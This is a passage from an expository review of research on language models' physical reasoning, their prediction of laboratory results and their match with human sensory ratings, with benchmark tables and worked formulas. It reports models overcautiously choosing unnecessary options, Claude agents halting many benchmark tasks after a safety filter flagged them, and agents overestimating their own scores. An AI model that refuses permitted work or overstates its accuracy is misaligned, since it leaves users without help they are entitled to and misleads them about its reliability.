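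A correct answer does not prove that a model thought about the car, because a model that always recommended driving would also pass. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of situations that differ by only a word or two. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, they can walk. If they are moving a lamp instead of a couch, they can carry it. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it was not:

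| | Chosen when necessary | Chosen when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the same people's ratings decided which situations went into the test.

Claude Opus 4.6 no longer makes the original error. It recognised every situation that required the more demanding option, and its remaining errors were all overcautious. Other models still made the original error in July 2026. When something had to be physically present, as the car must be at the car wash, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models recommended driving in only 46% of their answers on average. Success on the famous car wash question is weak evidence of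 improvement, because later models may have read the answer online.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 questions that hide a physical or practical impossibility among irrelevant numbers. Examples include lighting a lighter 50 metres under water and carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues kept questions that had made a model fail, so these scores greatly exaggerate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

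### Physical concepts as drawings

Researchers can also present a familiar fact in an unfamiliar form. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduced PhysiCo, a test of 52 school-level concepts such as gravity and buoyancy. Each question shows three pairs of before-and-after drawings made of coloured squares on a grid, and the model chooses the concept they illustrate from four options. In one example for gravity, an apple falls from a tree.

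Models could name these concepts from written definitions, and the GPT models did so at least 95% of the time. But when the concepts were drawn on grids, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 40 percentage points below people. Showing models more grids, or training them on grids, helped little. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* treats this as evidence that the models repeat definitions without understanding them.

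That conclusion depends on what the drawings measure, because recognising gravity in a drawing of a parabola requires seeing a curve in an array of squares as well as knowing about gravity. The models could recognise the same concepts in photographs, so their knowledge was not confined to definitions. All the models named here are at least a generation old, and reading grids has become much less of an obstacle since GPT-4o. Almost every language model once did poorly on ARC, the puzzle collection whose format PhysiCo borrowed. GPT-4o solved about 5% of it, but an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% in December 2024. ARC puzzles require the missing grid rather than the name of a physical concept, so the improvement makes a narrower gap on PhysiCo likely but does not prove it.

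### Why models overlook facts they know

Song and colleagues report one proposed explanation, that models lack bodily experience. Someone who has taken a car to be washed may simply picture the car at the car wash.

However, models often have the necessary knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got it wrong in all 20 trials. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, but gave it no new information about cars, it was right in 85% of trials. Telling it the model of the car and where it was parked raised this only to 30%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that once the distracting task was removed, models could often state the fact they had missed.

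*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same instructions Jo used produced the right answer in 100 out of 100 trials, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. This makes it unlikely that the instructions merely pushed the model towards driving, which Jo's result alone could not rule out. A model does not need bodily experience to work out that the car has to be there, though such experience could still affect which facts come to mind first. It matters more for skills such as driving, which *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested with a real car.

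Facts left out of the question also help explain the wrong answers, mainly because models overlook them and not because the question is truly ambiguous. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* lists what a reader has to assume: that the person is with their car, that the car works, and that they want to wash it at this car wash. A model that assumed otherwise could reasonably recommend walking. But people largely agree on such assumptions, and Li and colleagues kept only situations in which at least four of five raters chose the same action. Stating the missing fact helped the models that had overlooked it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, which would remove most of its misses.

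The best-supported explanation is that the short distance acts as a misleading cue. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They measured each model's preference as

s = ln(p_walk / p_drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that had understood the car-wash problem would favour driving at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips:

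s_car wash ≈ s_coffee shop + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number that represents the effect of needing the car. In six of the seven models, its magnitude was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance, so they recommended driving only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but partly by luck, because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. There, s was 0.9, which means a 71% chance of walking rather than driving. A shift of about −2.5 lowers s to −1.6 and the chance of walking to 17%. Under Wunderlich's slightly different wording, the same model recommended driving only once in ten attempts.

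A misleading cue cannot explain every error, because models also chose the demanding option when nothing required it. Some seem generally cautious, and instructions can make them more so. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it identified no more of the real requirements and applied nonexistent ones about 5 percentage points more often.

Newton's law may act as a similar cue in the invented worlds. Gemini's prompt described a block that stops the instant the pull ends, yet Gemini usually proposed rules in which force causes acceleration. Neither failure came from a lack of measurements, since the prompt included the observations of the block and the need to bring the car is common knowledge.

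## Tests of predicting an experiment before it is run

Laboratory experiments are a harder test of prediction than the invented worlds or the car-wash questions, because researchers usually run experiments to settle questions that theory and earlier results leave open. Current models solve nearly all well-posed theoretical problems, so experiments are a better way to find what good reasoning cannot supply.

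Testing whether a language model can predict an experiment's outcome requires results that were not in its training data. Researchers mostly take these results from recent papers, so the experiments have already been run. A few come from laboratories that have not published them.

### Picking the real result from two

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced BrainBench, a test made from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question shows two versions of an abstract with the same background and methods, but one reports what the researchers found and the other reports an altered result. The test-taker has to pick the real one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

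The human experts simply chose a version. For the models, Luo and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two versions, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)/N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the abstract, and p1 to pN are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities serves as the measure of its confidence. In an illustration from a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173. This means the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of 1/1.459, or 69%, in the real version and 46% in the altered one.

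The models picked the real result about 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists about 63%. Both were more accurate when their confidence was higher. BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues trained further on neuroscience papers, scored higher than both.

Choosing between two written results is easier than producing one, and it may require less understanding of the experiment than it seems. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. For example, a link between a brain region and a type of memory recurs in the literature whether the text runs forward or backward, and a model can use it to tell a likely finding from an unlikely one. This is still prediction, but it should work best when new results resemble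 old ones.

The follow-up used the same benchmark, so it does not show whether models have the same advantage in other sciences or when nobody offers them the answer.

### 405 recent experiments

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) recruited scientists to write 405 tasks about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. Each task is to predict an experiment's outcome from a description of its set-up and planned measurements.

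About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice questions. One is about whether white-faced capuchin monkeys tolerate each other more than brown capuchins do, and whether they are better at puzzles. Another 32% require an answer in words, such as what happens to a beam of cold atoms when the trapping lasers become more powerful. The remaining 28% require a number, which must fall within a range that the task's writers set.

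Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models with web search turned off, so that they could not look up the papers. The newest were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. A separate group of scientists, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions. The models' scores ranged from 14% to 26%, and the scientists got 82 of the 405 tasks right, or 20%. The table shows the scores by type of question:

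| | Multiple choice | In words | Numerical | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| Human experts | 27% | 22% | 9% | 20% |

Most multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The experts scored barely higher than that, and some of the weaker models scored lower. The wrong options were ones that a sensible but mistaken assumption would lead to. The models scored lower on the same experiments when the options were removed.

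Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts is only suggestive. With 405 tasks, chance alone typically moves each score by about two percentage points. The lead also comes mostly from chemistry, where Gemini scored 26% and the experts 9%. In physics, both scored 26%.

The experts may not have been the best judges for each question. Sehwag and colleagues matched people to tasks by specialty, but the specialties they list for particle physics include zoology, and those for organic chemistry include educational technology. A scientist who works on the exact system in question might do considerably better than 20%.

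### Knowing which predictions to trust

An unreliable predictor can still be useful if its confidence indicates which of its predictions are likely to be right. Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated predictor gives outcomes an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

In SciPredict, models and experts rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). The two ends of the scale gave very different results:

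| | Correct when rated impossible | Correct when rated very feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | about 5% | about 80% |
| Models | about 20% | about 20% |

Suppose, to simplify, that an expert answers 100 questions and uses only the two extreme ratings, rating 20 questions very feasible and 80 impossible. The expert gets 16 of the 20 right and 4 of the 80, for a total of 20. A model that gives the same number of each rating also gets 20 right, but at the same rate in both groups. A laboratory that acts only on the predictions rated very feasible will be right 16 times out of 20 with the expert and 4 times out of 20 with the model.

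The experts' 80% accuracy applies only to the tasks they gave the top rating, which were a minority. They answered only 82 tasks correctly in total, so they cannot have given that rating to more than about 100.

Models were also right more often on the tasks that the experts had judged feasible, so some experiments are easier to predict than others. The models' own ratings largely failed to identify these experiments, so a laboratory could have an expert decide which of a model's predictions to use.

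The models' feasibility ratings had some relation to their accuracy, however. Claude Opus 4.5 gave numerical questions an average rating of 2.0 and multiple-choice questions 3.2, and it got far fewer of the numerical ones right. But it gave its highest average rating, 3.5, to questions answered in words, on which it scored only 18%.

The models tested on BrainBench were more often right when they were confident, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' internal probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated ratings lack.

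### Ranking experiments with tools and eight hours

SciPredict tested what a model could predict from memory and reasoning. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models as agents. Each agent had a computer with a graphics processor and up to eight hours per task. It could search the web and install scientific software, but the rules forbade looking up the study behind the task or the results of similar experiments.

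Each task describes several wet-lab experiments, which use real chemicals, materials or living cells. The agent ranks them from the lowest to the highest measured value, such as the strength of a glue or the amount of protein a cell produces. Tu and colleagues took 100 public tasks from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Another 16 tasks came from partner laboratories' unpublished experiments.

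They scored the rankings by rank correlation. If there are n experiments without ties, and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect order gives 1, an exactly reversed order gives −1, and random orders average 0. Suppose an agent ranks five experiments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their measured ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The differences are −2, 1, −1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. The score is

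ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5

Five experiments form ten pairs, and this prediction puts seven of them in the right order. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 would score at least as well as this prediction's 0.5, so that score is weak evidence of skill on a small task. Tu and colleagues calculated a chance threshold for each task, a score that only about 5% of random rankings exceed. For tasks with fewer than seven experiments, the threshold was at least 0.71.

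They tested twelve models, one of them at two levels of effort. The table gives a selection of the results on the public tasks, with average scores adjusted for which tasks each agent completed:

| Agent | Tasks scored | Average score | Tasks above chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 50% |
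| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.308 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 36% |

The best average is close to the score in the worked example, and Claude Opus 5.5 put about 70% of pairs in the right order. Someone choosing among reaction conditions would care more about the top of the list. The experiment an agent ranked highest was in fact the highest between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 16% for random rankings. That would save a laboratory some work but would not replace the experiments.

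### Why more computation did not help

GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort, and cost about five times as much on the same task. Its average score was slightly lower at maximum effort, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Across all the agents, longer runs were not detectably more accurate than shorter ones.

The records of the runs suggest why. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra usually had a complete ranking about a quarter of the way through a run, and that draft was as accurate as the ranking it submitted. It spent much of the remaining time revising, but when it swapped two experiments, the new order was right no more often than after a similar random swap.

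Extra time helps more in a derivation because the solver can check the work using units and extreme cases. The agents had no such check on their most important decision, what to base the ranking on. With more time they could calculate a quantity more precisely, but they needed a measurement to find out whether it was the right quantity.

The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. On the same score, agents' rankings agreed with each other at 0.52 on average, but with the measurements at only 0.33. If the agents' errors were unrelated, their rankings would agree with each other at only about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. Differences in difficulty between tasks would raise that figure a little, but most of the agreement must come from shared assumptions.

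One such assumption was that results rise or fall steadily with whatever the researchers varied. When experiments differed in temperature, concentration or another numerical condition, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed that condition almost exactly, but only 11% of the measured orders did. In one task, the measured order of six copper-gold electrodes was almost unrelated to their gold content. Seven agents ranked the electrodes by composition in one direction and four in the opposite direction, so all eleven scored close to zero.

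The assumption is more sensible than these figures suggest. Tu and colleagues deliberately avoided experiments in which the result simply rises or falls with one condition, because extending a trend would have made them too easy to predict. In ordinary laboratory work, following the trend would succeed more often.

Averaging the agents' rankings helped a little, raising the score by 0.081 over a typical single ranking. As with averaging people's reports, it did not remove errors that all the agents shared. On one cancer task, eleven agents agreed with each other at 0.90 but scored only 0.27 on average, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

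The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the 63 reports where an agent volunteered the score it expected, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49. Agents that expected a high score were hardly more likely to get one. These results cover only the agents that volunteered a figure, but they suggest that the calibration problem in SciPredict persists in models newer than those of 2025.

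### When the calculation is about something else

In one of the chemistry tasks, the agents had to rank 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction by yield, which is the amount of the wanted product as a share of the most the reaction could give. All 13 started from the same compound, an amine-borane, and differed only in the base the chemists added.

An agent cannot calculate the yield of such a reaction directly, because a base can speed up one step, slow down another, bind to the copper or encourage side reactions that use up the starting material. The agent therefore calculates something simpler as a stand-in for the yield. One agent ranked the bases partly by their strength in water, although the reaction took place in an organic solvent, where the order of strengths can be different.

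A more sophisticated calculation can also mislead. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had a draft that would have scored 0.818. It then calculated that part of the molecule could move to the copper by another route, so it ranked one base higher, and its score fell to 0.747. That route may well be possible, but it does not necessarily control the yield. Both scores were far above the task's chance threshold of 0.47, so the agent's chemical knowledge was already useful before any calculation.

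Even if an agent studies the right step, small errors matter. The rate of a reaction step depends on the height of its energy barrier, ΔG, roughly as

rate ∝ e^(−ΔG/RT)

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so an error of 5 in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 7. Approximate calculations on copper compounds can easily be wrong by that much, which is enough to reorder 13 similar reactions.

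A task about eight fluorescent compounds shows more clearly how a good calculation can answer the wrong question. The agents had to rank the compounds by quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed light that they give back as fluorescence. If an excited molecule emits light at rate kr and loses its energy in other ways at rate kn, the quantum yield is

Φ = kr / (kr + kn)

The emission rate kr is much easier to estimate with quantum chemistry than kn, but ranking compounds by kr alone can put their quantum yields in the wrong order. Suppose one compound has kr = 2 and kn = 8, and another has kr = 1 and kn = 0.25, in the same units. The first emits twice as fast, but its quantum yield is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the second.

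All 13 agents spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum calculations. The four that ranked the compounds mainly by the strength of emission scored between −0.50 and 0.17, while the five that ranked them by the processes that compete with emission scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The formula for Φ is in textbooks, so the weaker agents could have seen before starting that the strength of emission was only half of what they needed to calculate.

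Some failures were simpler mistakes that more care would have prevented, without any new measurement. In a task about a cobalt catalyst, three agents used similar methods, but one scored 0.829 and the other two scored −0.429. One of the two had built the molecule with the wrong three-dimensional arrangement, and the other had left out hydrogen atoms despite a software warning that they were missing.

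### How far to trust the scores

Tu and colleagues selected most of the public tasks in Science Prediction Universe partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. This could make all the agents, especially GPT-6 Astra, look worse than they are. The 16 unpublished tasks provide a check, because no model's score influenced their selection. On those tasks, the eleven agents that completed at least nine had average scores from 0.206 to 0.405. Selection for difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, although the sample is small and half of these 16 tasks involve one family of antibody fragments.

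Agents could not have found or remembered the results of the unpublished tasks, because no website or training text could have contained them. Twelve of the thirteen agents still produced better-than-chance rankings on these tasks. On the public tasks, agents came across identifying details of the source study in 110 of 1,300 runs, but this gave no agent a clear advantage.

Safety refusals make the top of the table less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped on 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69, because Anthropic's filter flagged those tasks as a possible biological risk. Most of the remaining tasks were in materials science. Claude Opus 5.5 was still first on the 28 tasks that every agent completed, but its score provides very little evidence about its ability in biology, where it completed four public tasks, and none about medicine, where it completed no tasks.

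Measurement noise limits how well anyone could predict the results. Suppose repeating an experiment gave results that correlated with the originals at 0.8. Someone who knew the true values exactly would score only about √0.8, or 0.89, against either set. Tu and colleagues avoided groups of experiments with nearly equal results, so noise probably explains only a small part of the gap between 0.478 and 1.

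In SciPredict, the accepted range for numerical answers depended on how the original paper reported its uncertainty. For one time constant, any answer from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds counted as correct, a 21-fold range. When a paper gave no uncertainty, the task's writers often allowed about 10% either way. The numerical scores therefore combine very loose targets with very strict ones.

Both benchmarks also draw on published papers, and journals prefer surprising results. Routine experiments may be easier to predict than these.

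Tu and colleagues did not test human scientists on Science Prediction Universe, so the agents' low scores do not show whether a chemist given the same eight hours would do better or worse. SciPredict and BrainBench did test human experts, and the best models did at least as well as the experts on both.

### Knowledge, theory or measurement

Sometimes a prediction fails because the predictor does not know about an earlier result. One SciPredict question is about collisions between gold nuclei in STAR, a particle detector in New York State. The task is to predict a ratio that describes how the number of protons minus the number of antiprotons varies from one collision to the next. The ratio would be 1 if the particles appeared independently of each other. The expert who answered remembered that an earlier round of the experiment had found about 0.4 and gave that answer, which was just inside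 the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. They rated the question as very feasible to answer without running the experiment, but this was true only because someone had already run a similar one.

Missing knowledge seems to explain a fairly small share of the models' errors. When Sehwag and colleagues added background facts that experts had collected, the models' accuracy rose by only about three percentage points on average. The models already had more than 70% of those facts, and repeating these still helped. As with the car wash, part of the difficulty was identifying which of the facts they already had mattered. Background that the models wrote themselves usually made their predictions worse.

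For other predictions, the agents lack an adequate theory of what the instrument will record. Two of the unpublished tasks involve solutions of the same lithium salt in different solvents. When the agents ranked the solutions by conductivity, all thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked them by the range of voltages each solution withstands before breaking down, the scores fell to between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity depends largely on well-documented properties, such as viscosity. Breakdown also depends on what happens at the surface of the electrode, and the mostly negative scores suggest that the agents shared a theory that was wrong for this measurement. A better theory might correct the ranking without a new experiment, but the agents had no way to discover that they needed a better theory.

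In the remaining cases, even a good theory does not determine the answer. One task was to rank a thin-film strain sensor's responses at four temperatures. Ten of the thirteen agents assumed a steady trend and did poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.978 after arguing from the physics of the film that the highest temperature, 900 °C, should rank last. But its report described the other three as nearly tied and its confidence as low, so it may have been partly lucky with their order.

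One numerical question in SciPredict asks how far the output of a modulator, a device that uses a voltage to control a beam of light, drifted under steady light. The modulator was made from a thin film of lithium niobate, and the accepted answer is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. Physicists know that the output of such devices drifts and that brighter light makes the drift worse. But the size of the drift, like the cooling constant of a teacup, probably depends on details that the description does not fully determine, in this case how the laboratory made the film. An agent that could operate the modulator could measure the drift in 16 minutes, the length of the original test.

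## Comparisons of model and human reports of sensation

An instrument can measure how far a modulator's output drifts, but researchers have to ask people whether salt tastes more like a salt substitute than like sugar. Psychologists have collected such reports in standard forms for decades, so researchers can ask a language model, which has never tasted anything, the same questions and check how closely its answers match people's.

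Most of these studies score the match by correlation, which, like the rank correlation for predicted experiments, compares the pattern of ratings and ignores their level. If people rate the sweetness of three foods as 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rated every food two points too high.

### Judging sounds, colours and tastes from a description

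Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of stimuli were. The people in the comparison had heard the tones, seen the colours or tasted the flavours. The models received written specifications instead, such as the code #FF0000 for pure red, together with three examples of human ratings. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the table shows the highest correlation between a model's average ratings and the human data:

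| Sense | Stimuli | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Speech sounds | 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

For loudness and taste, the human data were mistakes instead of ratings. If pxy is the probability that people take stimulus x for stimulus y, the similarity of the two is

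s = √(pxy pyx / (pxx pyy))

Suppose people mistake salt for its substitute 30% of the time, mistake the substitute for salt equally often, and identify each correctly 60% of the time. The similarity between the two is then 0.5.

The three senses at the top of the table have something in common. Numbers describe their stimuli, and those numbers largely determine how similar two stimuli seem. A tone with frequency f, in hertz, has the position

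p = 12 log2(f/440) + 69

on a scale of semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. Tones further apart on this scale usually sound less alike, so a model could do well by subtracting one position from another. A colour code likewise states how much red, green and blue light to mix. The word "oboe" contains no such information, so for instruments a model has to rely on what people have written about their sound.

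Western listeners find two tones an octave (12 semitones) apart more alike than their distance would suggest. The models' ratings had the same peak at 12 semitones, which subtraction alone does not explain. The human ratings of pitch were new, so the models could not have memorised them, but they could have learned about octaves from books on music theory.

Marjieh and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human performance on pitch and consonants, the two senses for which they had measured how well people agree. When they split the raters into halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. The comparison is generous to GPT-4, because the average of a whole panel is steadier than the average of half of it. If two halves correlate at r, two full panels should correlate at

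R = 2r/(1 + r)

For consonants, R is 0.63, so someone who knew the true average exactly would score √0.63, or 0.79. GPT-4 scored 0.57, well below that limit. On pitch it scored 0.92, and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.97.

The names GPT-4 gave to colours depended on the language of the prompt. Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 and people choose names for 330 colours from a list of 15. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and when prompted in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues between these two words much as Russian speakers did. It overused turquoise, choosing it for 46 colours, while people chose it for 15.

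### Rating words by sense and by movement

Most things that people see and touch have no numerical code. Sensorimotor norms cover more of them by recording average human ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense or part of the body. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words on five parts of the body and six senses, including interoception, the perception of states inside the body such as hunger. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features less tied to the body, such as how good, how exciting or how easy to imagine a word's meaning is.

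Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, using 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. When the Lancaster questions asked how far the models experienced something through a sense or a movement, the models gave no ratings and replied that they had no biological body. Xu and colleagues changed the question to how far "human beings" experience it, so the models' ratings were explicitly predictions of what people would report.

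For each feature, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the model's and people's average ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. It reached only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, even though this feature, like the first two, is not tied to a particular sense.

Averages hide differences between people, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual's as closely as another person's did. For all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body, they found no evidence that GPT-4 matched individuals less closely than other people did. The other three models matched individuals less closely than other people did on every sense and every part of the body.

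A further comparison takes several features together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count as well. Each word becomes a list of ratings, and the distance between words x and y is

d = √[(x1 − y1)² + (x2 − y2)² + …]

with one term for each feature. Xu and colleagues calculated the distances between all pairs of words for each model and each person, then correlated the two sets. The two OpenAI models agreed with people almost as well about the senses as about non-sensory features, with a difference of only about 0.02, but their agreement about movement was about 0.21 lower. The two Google models were more than 0.2 lower on both.

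GPT-4 did better than the study's title suggests, recovering a good deal about the senses. Movement was the more consistent weakness. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, but the ratings do not distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's models gave these ratings in May and June 2023. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave words ratings closer to people's than smaller models did, though every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other.

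Newer models do better on the senses. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. Five were sensory, and one, self-motion, concerned movement. Here are some of the correlations with human ratings:

| Model | Sensory features | Self-motion | All 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
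| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Two panels of people would agree at about 0.87 across all 14 features. The two Google Gemma 3 models shown here have 4 billion and 27 billion adjustable weights. The smaller one did not match the sensory ratings to any useful degree, while the larger one matched them fairly well.

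Larger models were not reliably better on self-motion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than the small Gemma. Gemini is unlikely to have learned less about movement, so part of the problem may be how it interprets the question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than these models and may do better.

### Whether training on images helped

Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of training on images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. They treated GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images and the other two as trained on text alone. GPT-4 and Gemini improved most on features that correlate with visual ratings in people, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models.

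This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, where pictures should help little. Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4's training contained. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes the June 2023 version used in its experiments as trained exclusively on text. A controlled test would train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

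### What models mention without being asked

A rating question names the feature to be rated, but in ordinary use a model has to decide whether to mention a smell or a feeling. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this too, by repeating a psychology experiment in which people list four things that come to mind for an abstract noun. For "sympathy", the instructions give "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers.

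An older language model then sorted the answers into four categories: something the senses can detect (hug), a social situation (friends), an inner state (joy) or a verbal association (sun). Each word's profile was the share of its answers in each category, such as half inner states and half associations. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the profiles from the models' answers with those from people's answers across 293 nouns.

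The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two panels of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. The leading models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.37 and the human figure was 0.92. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, just as the agents shared wrong assumptions about laboratory experiments.

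On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when they rated features and 32% when they listed properties freely, so different words do not fully explain the gap between the tasks. The models evidently had information that they did not use when listing properties. In the car-wash tests, too, models could often state the missing fact when asked directly.

Chlapanis and colleagues also found that some patterns of internal activity in two Gemma models rose and fell with human ratings of the senses or emotions, occasionally more closely than the models' own ratings did. When the researchers artificially strengthened a sensory pattern in the smaller model, the share of sensory properties in its lists rose by about five percentage points. The model therefore contained sensory information that could influence its answers, but strengthening it did not close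 the gap with people.

The human ceiling makes the gap look larger than it would be against an individual, however. It compares one panel with another, while a single model answering ten times is more like one person than a panel. In the second experiment, about 30 people answered for each word. If r is the correlation between two individuals' answers, panels of N people correlate at

R = Nr/(1 + (N − 1)r)

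With N = 30 and R = 0.92, r is about 0.28, so one person's answers would correlate with a panel's at √(rR), or about 0.5. The best model scored below this on abstract words, at 0.37, but on concrete words the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, so the best were about level with a typical person. The comparison slightly favours the models, because their answers are averaged over ten runs, which removes some of the chance variation that a person's single set of answers still contains.

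Training for conversation explains another part of the gap, since versions of the models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to human reports. Asking a model explicitly how a material feels may therefore bring out information that its answers would otherwise omit.

### Human-like concepts from text alone

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the other studies. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it name the thing described. Given 24 examples, it was right 89% of the time. They then used the model's internal state just before it produced the word as its representation of the concept, and measured which concepts had similar representations.

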